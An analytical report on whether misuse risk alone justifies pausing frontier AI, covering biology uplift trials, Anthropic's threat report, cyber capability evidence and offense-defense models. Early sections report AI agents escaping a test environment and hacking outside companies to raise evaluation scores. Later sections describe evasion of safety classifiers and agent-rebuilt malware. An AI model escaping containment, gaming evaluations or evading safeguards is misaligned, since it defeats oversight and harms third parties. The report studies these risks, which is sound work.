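# Whether misuse risk alone can justify pausing frontier AI development

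## What does it mean to pause AI over misuse alone?

Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to cause serious harm. The cases that get the most attention are biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the seizure of political power. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, some heads of AI companies have called for slower development of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. They often cite misuse as a reason, but seldom as the only one. Whether misuse alone could justify a pause is hard to settle, because less drastic measures could be tried first, such as safeguards on the models, control over who may use them, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and spending on defence.

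### Misuse, misalignment and accident

Suppose a city loses its electricity after an AI system interferes with the grid. This is misuse if a criminal gang told the system to do it, misalignment if the system was pursuing an aim that neither its developer nor its users intended, and an accident if an engineer connected a badly tested system to the controls and it made a mistake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, make a similar distinction in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They write that most of the large-scale dangers come from AI as an increasingly capable tool, and they treat separately systems that stop being tools and become able to disempower humanity permanently.

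Considering misuse alone means assuming that models stay tools. In this report, an obedient model is one that reliably does what those entitled to instruct it ask, including refusing a user when its developer has told it to. An obedient model can still be fooled by a user who passes off an attack as a security test or finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Both cases count as misuse because a person is deliberately fooling the model.

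Assuming that models are obedient removes two arguments for a pause. The first is that a model might itself turn on people, which could justify a pause even if nobody misused AI. The second, a popular one, is that a pause would give researchers time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to have the aims their developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two of such research would now be worth a great deal. If models are already obedient, though, alignment research has little left to add, and the time would have to go into defenses against misuse, such as vaccines, software patches and screening.

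Making a model obedient does not protect against misuse by people who are entitled to give it orders. A government or company that wanted to seize power would find an obedient model more useful than one that might disobey.

The assumption that models are obedient is a stipulation, and events in 2026 showed that it does not describe current models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that work through long computer tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures from three more developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had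 hacked three organisations, and Meta and Google reported break-ins by their own models. Not all of these incidents are clear evidence of disobedience. Accident probably explains part of the behaviour, since Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing and Google's model was taking a test of its hacking ability.

### What would stop, and what would not

A general pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of the training of more capable models, whatever their use. Scher and colleagues propose an unusually detailed version, an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about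 5 × 10^24, so even new runs of that size would be illegal. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a simpler stopgap, a temporary American ban on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

Neither version of the pause takes away the models people already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reassures a general audience that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as before. This limits what a pause can do about misuse, since attackers could keep using those models too.

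A release hold delays or limits access to a finished model while development continues. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on one such hold, in which Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had postponed the early training of its next model from November to January. Johnson conflates the two delays, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes them. The training delay is a small pause by a single company, and in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei gives security and alignment as the reasons, with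 no particular incident behind the decision. The training delay relates to misuse only indirectly, through the risk of theft. Scripps News mentions new computing systems to stop thieves from copying the model, and a thief could remove its safeguards.

Targeted measures address a particular harm. For example, in mid-2025 Anthropic began running additional classifiers that detect and block output related to bioweapons. Amodei, quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026), says that for some models they make up close to 5 per cent of total inference costs, the costs of running a finished model for users. That is a noticeable expense for a company, but a small one compared with halting development.

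### How much a pause could prevent

Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. Uplift is how much more successful people are at a task with the model, as measured against a control group without it. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could do with other available tools, including weaker models. If the control group had only a search engine, a trial can find a large uplift from a model whose marginal risk is small.

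A pause today would prevent only the misuse that new models would add, because attackers would keep today's models. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 per cent of would-be attackers succeed with the internet alone, 6 per cent with today's best model and 7 per cent with next year's. A trial comparing next year's model with the internet would find an uplift of 5 percentage points, but a pause would prevent only 1 of them. If the figures were instead 2, 3 and 20 per cent, a pause would prevent 17 of the 18 points. Evidence that current models are dangerous therefore does not by itself support a pause.

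Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Someone running it on his own machines can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can neither monitor him nor recall the copy. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, holding back closed models no longer keeps that capability from attackers who can run the open one. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period when a capability exists at the frontier but is not yet widely available.

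Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic pointed to the danger of biological attacks and said it wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. But the company also said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

### The argument for a pause

The best-known calls for slower development do not argue from misuse alone, so a reader has to piece that argument together. It needs five premises:

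1. More capable models add materially to people's power to do mass harm.
2. Some people will try to use that power.
3. Targeted measures will not contain the danger.
4. A pause would lower total risk, not merely postpone it.
5. The gain from a pause would exceed its cost.

If AI models give people more power and some people would abuse it, there is reason to act, but better classifiers or DNA screening might be enough. Justifying a general pause requires showing that such targeted measures would let through enough harm to outweigh the benefits a pause would forgo in medicine, science and economic growth. No targeted measure will stop every attack, so the dispute is over how much harm would get through and whether a pause would prevent more of it than the same effort applied elsewhere.

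Whether postponing a model reduces misuse risk depends on what determines when defences are ready. Suppose a new model would add a small risk r per year until defences catch up with it. If a defence, such as a faster way of making vaccines, will be ready on a certain date whatever the AI companies do, then a pause of d years that ends before that date removes d years of exposure and lowers the total risk by roughly r × d. But perhaps people build the defence only after the model is out and they have seen what it can do. Then the pause delays the defence as much as the model, and the exposure lasts just as long. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to assume that defences would improve during the wait. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face breach he told a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. That is close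 to a misuse argument, though an escape by OpenAI's own agents prompted it.

### Who wants to slow down, and on what ground

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which collected 1,386 signatures. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate until no one can understand or control the systems. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

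Their statement never mentions misuse. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, reduce it to three claims about automated AI research: that companies are close to it, that it would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with those risks. Still, some signatories may have misuse in mind, because the statement doesn't specify the full nature of the threat. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength, since it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The computer security researcher Dawn Song does cite misuse in a comment published with the letter. She writes that frontier agents can now find and exploit real software vulnerabilities, which could enable cyberattacks at scale "without appropriate safeguards". That qualification matters because safeguards are a targeted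 measure.

Amodei's September essay mentions misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism in a single clause, in a list of AI's risks. He says two other things convinced him of the need to slow down: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack. He treats the attack as a case of misalignment and worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His proposal is also milder than a pause, since "pacing does not mean halting model training". According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for better-run operations, alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more testing. Of these, testing would probably do the most against a malicious user.

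In his plan for dealing with China, as described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei imagines agreements at four levels, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The item aimed at misuse is therefore a narrow prohibition. He is blunter in his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. That comes close to denying the third premise. He also runs a company that would lose a great deal from a pause, so his word should not settle the matter. However, ABC News quotes him in favour of blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching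 improvements in safety and security, which would allow a pause triggered by failed safeguards.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, far more than Amodei wants, and they name misuse among the risks that might warrant one. But they think humanity could probably survive an AI-assisted cyberattack or engineered disease, and they say their main motives are misalignment and AI takeover. They consider a halt the only acceptable response to those dangers, whereas they claim only that it would be an effective tool against misuse, which leaves open whether its drawbacks would be worse than those of the alternatives. The drawbacks they list include lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, some added risk of authoritarian rule, and losses for industry and financial markets. They accept all of these because they are weighing them against human extinction, which they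 call unacceptable even at a 10 per cent chance. Someone who assumes obedient models cannot appeal to the risk of extinction from misaligned AI, and would have to show that misuse could do comparable damage.

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks misuse risk alone could justify a pause. Introducing Fist and Khan's article, he says there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two by designing "superviruses", and that whether a nihilist, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI released them might be a secondary question. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if models were obedient. He has not worked out a case for a pause, and says he had stayed out of the debate until then. His first example of what slower development would allow time for is better security around biological laboratories, which governments could start on without slowing AI.

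## How much do frontier models help someone build a biological weapon?

Noah Smith's fear of AI-designed superviruses depends on the first premise of the argument for a pause, that more capable models materially increase people's power to do mass harm. Researchers have tested this premise for biology in several experiments, and the results differ greatly depending on whether participants worked at a computer or in a laboratory.

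### Four stages

A biological attack has roughly four stages: planning it, acquiring materials and equipment, producing the agent and releasing it. Failure at any stage ends the attempt, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each stage. The chance of completing all four is about 6 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). A model that raised only the chance of success at planning, to 90 per cent, would bring the total to 11 per cent. If it raised the chance at every stage to 90 per cent, the total would be 66 per cent.

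A model that helps a little at every stage of an attack can increase the risk more than one that helps a lot at a single stage. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of four stages, raising each chance to 60 per cent increases the overall chance from about 6 to 13 per cent, slightly more than near-mastery of planning alone would. This arithmetic is crude, because an attacker can try again after a failure, and someone who is good at one stage is probably good at others. But it shows why a model's excellent biology exam results are not enough to determine how dangerous it is. The experiments so far cover knowledge, planning and parts of production. None required participants to obtain restricted materials or release anything.

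### Tests at a computer

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study, in which people play the attacker. Some participants planned biological attacks with a language model and others with only the internet. The two groups' plans differed little in quality, and those written with a model still had major flaws. Refusals also hindered participants, because the models had their ordinary safeguards. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are several generations old.

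In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. ("In silico" means on a computer, and "dual-use" describes knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons.) They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and tested them on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long programming tasks. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, knew some programming, and typically did one long task each in one of those two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

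Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without models on four of the problem sets, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. The comparison somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so people skilled at using the models could have gained more. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

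The sample is small, and some participants had worked on evaluating language models before, which most would-be attackers have not. A bigger limitation is that Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers, and someone who is four times as accurate on a test is not necessarily four times as likely to produce a virus.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in daily four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together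 resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The researchers told them only the goal of each task, and they had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The trial measured what the models could do without the safety classifiers that developers use to restrict them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did (5.2 per cent), as did five people without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. The models seem to have been most useful for growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with them and 55.3 per cent without, just short of statistical significance. They were unreliable for assembling DNA, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong supplies. Both groups rated YouTube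 as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn manual technique by watching someone.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would be a rise in completion from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent.

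In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. If a factor of 1.4 applied at each of three stages, it would compound to almost threefold. But their estimate for the three core tasks together is only about 1.3, possibly because the models were so unreliable on DNA. The intermediate steps gave a more consistent sign that the models helped, as a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

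The researchers made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker by supplying a working laboratory and all the materials, and by simplifying some tasks. Even the few participants who finished therefore did not show that they could set up a laboratory of their own. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and might learn to use the models better. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although those who uploaded more did no better at growing cells.

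METR (2026) reports that the trial's result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. The forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

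### What the developers' thresholds mean

AI companies have to decide how to release their models before such trials are finished, so they set thresholds in advance. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 applies to models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 applies to models that could help more capable people make novel weapons, which could do far more damage.

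An older threshold, AI Safety Level 3, resembled CB-1. Anthropic described its decision to turn on the corresponding protections for Claude Opus 4 as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). It had not shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A developer may apply a threshold's safeguards only because it is no longer confident that the model falls below it.

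Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give more cause for concern about experts than about novices. The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates worked on written protocols. Those with access to models scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the evaluators did not consider even the best plans fully viable. In June, in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Whether such help is enough to cross the threshold is a matter of degree, and Anthropic makes that judgment about a model it sells.

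Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a threat report published in September 2026, states that tests of 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 clearly put them well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for current models, and it responded with stronger safeguards on Fable 5. The company, quoted in the Hindustan Times, says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

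### The scientists Anthropic banned

The same threat report also includes evidence from actual use, describing five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not assert that anyone intended harm. It withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the cases.

Two cases involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. In May 2026 Claude's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants intended to do the work at a military research institute. Their request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer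 it. Anthropic shut the platform's accounts, but the operator returned within days and then changed the software to send biology prompts to more permissive models. Claude still later helped edit the project's research outputs.

In the other gain-of-function case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this sort of work on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical.

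The remaining cases got past the classifiers more easily. A customer of a covert reseller had Opus 5, a far stronger model, draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposed experiments would have weakened a virus by removing a gene, though the same knowledge could help someone trying to strengthen one. Another researcher built an atlas of venom molecules with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep known catastrophic weapons away from novices, not to stop experts working on new molecules.

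Specialists disagree about what this evidence shows. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, read the report before publication. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes him calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic makes a weaker claim. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya work.

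Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longstanding critic of research that makes viruses more dangerous, has collected more sceptical reactions, with evident impatience. The virologist Marc Eloit saw nothing in the report that scientists could not have done without AI, though he thought AI put the methods within reach of more people. Kristian Andersen, another virologist, regarded the work as basic research. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence at George Mason University, said that nobody could tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme, and that he would want to see the researchers' publications, funding and affiliations.

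Anthropic does not serve the scientists' countries, so they had to hide who they were to use Claude for any purpose, even a harmless one. This weakens Wain-Hobson's objection that conscientious researchers would not have hidden their identities. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The scientists also told Claude to be vague about which toxins it was describing, which is harder to explain innocently, since a false address would have been enough to get access.

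Eloit's point matters more for deciding whether to pause. These were trained scientists, some with access to specialised laboratories, and Claude mainly helped them with planning, analysis and writing, which probably saved them time. None of the cases shows that a new model enabled an experiment that its predecessor could not have helped with, and the bird flu researcher was using old models. Weber himself concludes that companies should limit such capable models to trusted researchers, a targeted measure.

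### Models built for biology

The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, whom Wain-Hobson also quotes, does not think chatbots like Claude have transformed the threat from biological weapons, but he says AI models specialised in biology could. Some of these models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text and can propose new sequences with chosen properties.

In August 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had helped them compose complete working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, which infected and killed *E. coli*. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that nobody had previously used generative AI to create an organism not found in nature. Bacteriophages do not infect people,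 and designing a virus that kills bacteria in a dish falls far short of designing a human virus that spreads and causes severe disease. Still, the result makes AI-designed viruses harder to dismiss as science fiction.

A relatively lightweight model trained on detailed biological data can design new phages or toxins, according to the Hindustan Times. A pause on frontier models that only banned training above some amount of computing power could miss such models, unless governments wrote a separate rule for them.

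General models might nevertheless make the specialised ones easier to use. RAND notes that biological tools usually require expertise to operate, and that agents based on language models may reduce the expertise needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an association of leading AI companies, cites recent tests in which agents could choose and operate several such tools at a basic level. It also raises the possibility that agents could reconstruct a restricted tool from published papers and open-source code. If so, better general models would add to the danger even without more knowledge of virology.

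The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between AI lowering the barriers for people who lack expertise and AI raising the ceiling of harm, meaning the worst that skilled people could do. Most of its claims about each are forecasts based on conversations with experts. Bettelheim and Owens also describe expert forecasts, from a survey of more than 100 national security specialists. In that survey, 70 per cent said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, the result doesn't show how many think AI already increases the risk meaningfully.

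### No uplift, late trials or the wrong people

In the laboratory trial, the best models of mid-2025, with their classifiers off, made no detectable difference to whether novices completed the work. This supports the claim that uplift is unproven, but it does not show that the effect is zero. The trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, so it cannot rule one out, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

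Others reply that the trials are out of date. The participants finished in August 2025, the paper came out in February 2026, and the models they used are now more than a year old. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial, and says that companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Better models would probably make fewer of the DNA sequence mistakes that held participants back, but it is less clear that they would help with steady hands or sterile technique. Zhang and colleagues tested models from roughly the same generation that could already provide a great deal of biological knowledge, so lack of knowledge was probably not the novices' main problem in the lab.

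A third group thinks trials should test experts rather than novices. An expert can already do the laboratory work, knows what to ask, and notices when a model is wrong. The trial with Mythos Preview gives this view some support, as do the five cases, which all involved working scientists. An expert who is already strong at production might need help with only one of the four stages, design, where models are at their best. This group's view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of expert uplift, and the specialists in the national security survey thought the main threat comes from less skilled people and states. How many experts would want to carry out such an attack is a separate question.

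### Which results would justify a halt

The laboratory trial and the computer-based trial both compared models with the internet. Neither measured how much more a new model would help than today's models do, which is what matters for a pause. A more useful trial would compare a new model with today's, and test the new one with its safeguards on and off. The success rates below are invented.

| Today's models | New model, safeguards on | New model, safeguards off | What the result would support |
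|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | No new restrictions because of this model |
| 10% | 11% | 40% | Keeping the safeguards and protecting the model from theft |
| 10% | 38% | 40% | Holding back the release until the safeguards work |

Even the bottom row does not justify halting development, because the developer could keep the finished model to itself while research continued. Justifying a halt would also require showing that withholding the model would not contain the danger, for instance because thieves would copy it or a rival would soon publish an equivalent. Nobody can run a trial on a model that does not exist yet, so the case against training the next one would need a series of trials showing uplift rising steeply from one generation to the next. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, which could reveal such a trend. The first cost $1.9 million, a trivial sum for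 the companies involved.

A large gain in experts' ability to build a biological weapon would be harder to deal with than the same gain among novices. Anthropic concedes that a classifier cannot reliably infer an expert's intentions from a technical request, so filters alone would either block useful medical work or let dangerous work through. The obvious next step would be to restrict the model to vetted researchers. A pause would be easier to defend if vetting also failed, or if people with legitimate access were planning an attack.

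Waiting for trial results is also riskier with open-weight models than with closed ones. METR thinks a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable with a closed model, as long as misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial goes badly. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once the weights are out, so it would need the evidence before release.

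## Does more capable AI help cyber attackers or defenders more?

Cybersecurity has something close to a trial that compares a new model with its predecessor, while nobody has published a laboratory trial of that kind in biology. In spring 2026 Mozilla tested Claude Mythos Preview on version 150 of its Firefox browser, and found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), that was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison comes from the company that makes both models, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but extra effort probably does not explain a tenfold difference.

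An attacker with Mythos Preview could have found many of the same flaws, but Mozilla found them first and could fix them because it controls the code. So the first premise of the argument for a pause, about people's power to do mass harm, is easier to support in cybersecurity than in biology, but it does less to justify a pause. The same skill helps attackers break in and defenders keep them out, and much depends on who gets it first and how quickly they can act on it.

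### What the models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts in May and also cleared the institute's other simulation, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full attack. But the simulated network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The results show that the models can complete a long attack, but not that they can do so while a security team is watching.

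AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The estimate requires a model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

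On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. That level is roughly for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI makes this judgment about its own product, as Anthropic does with its biological thresholds.

AISI thinks AI models' hacking abilities increasingly come from general progress in programming and working independently, rather than from training specifically for hacking. This is one of the better arguments for a general pause, because a rule against training hacking models would achieve little if companies cannot improve a model's programming without also improving its hacking. Companies can still control who uses the model and what it refuses to do.

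In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier says the common belief that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models is "just not true". He offers no test results, and AISI's results point the other way. The security company XBOW also called Mythos Preview a significant step up on its benchmark for attacking websites. If Schneier is right, however, holding back Mythos Preview protected people less than Anthropic thought, because attackers already had equivalent tools.

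### What attackers have done with them

Anthropic's threat report that describes the five biology cases also covers cyberattacks that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models.

In one case from spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. He paid for none of the computing because he used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. He broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he targeted. With Claude's help, he exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name.

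Criminals who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group worked faster. In one breach, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

The Russian espionage case is worrying for a different reason. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, because the attacker had to build new ones by hand. In this case, AI agents checked whether security products had recognised the attackers' malicious software and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic links the attackers to a group known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, and says they targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

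A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had AI agents search security products and network equipment around the clock for zero-days, which are flaws their makers don't yet know about. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations in all.

Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such attacks are. There is also no control group, and some attackers were already skilled. Humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers mostly relied on stolen credentials, phishing and equipment its owners had not updated. AI cut the labour these methods require, which makes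 more victims worth attacking.

A pause would not have stopped these attacks, because the attackers used models already on sale. But the cases show that very different kinds of attackers adopt new models quickly. If a much stronger model became available to them, they would probably use it within months.

### Why attackers might gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their first example, a ground invasion between two small armies, the attacker breaks through a gap because the defender cannot cover the whole border. As both armies grow, the defender can eventually man the entire line and gains the advantage, since holding a position is usually easier than taking one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

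They argue that the search for software flaws follows the same pattern. In their model, a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and fixes D. The attacker can then expect to have this many flaws to exploit:

A × (N − D) / N

The fraction is the chance that the defender missed any given flaw. If N is 100 and both sides have equally good tools, each finds the same share q of the flaws. The attacker finds 100q flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − q of those, so 100q(1 − q) remain exploitable. That number is 9 when each side finds 10 per cent, peaks at 25 when each finds half, and falls back to 9 at 90 per cent, because the defender has by then fixed most of what the attacker finds.

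This makes the timing of a pause important. Stopping before the peak would prevent an increase in exploitable flaws but delay the later fall. Stopping at the peak would leave both sides with the tools that do the most damage. Nobody knows where on the curve the world is now, because nobody knows how many flaws remain to be found. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 but doesn't know whether that was most of them.

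Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it was unclear whether using AI to automate the search for software flaws would help attackers or defenders more in the short run. In the long run, they expected defenders to win decisively, but only if the tools became good enough to find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The simple model assumes that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to the flaws defenders find. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. If they found exactly the same flaws and defenders fixed them promptly, every flaw an attacker found would already be repaired.

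In the model, both sides also get their tools at the same time. If attackers instead get a new tool first and find half the flaws while defenders still find 10 per cent, 45 flaws are exploitable (100 × 0.5 × 0.9). If defenders get it first and the rates are reversed, 5 are exploitable (100 × 0.1 × 0.5), which is the case for giving defenders early access.

The most important assumption, however, is that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a share p of them, the number of exploitable flaws becomes 100q(1 − pq). The table shows the results, rounded to whole numbers.

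| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | They fix 80% | They fix 50% | They fix 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 | 74 |

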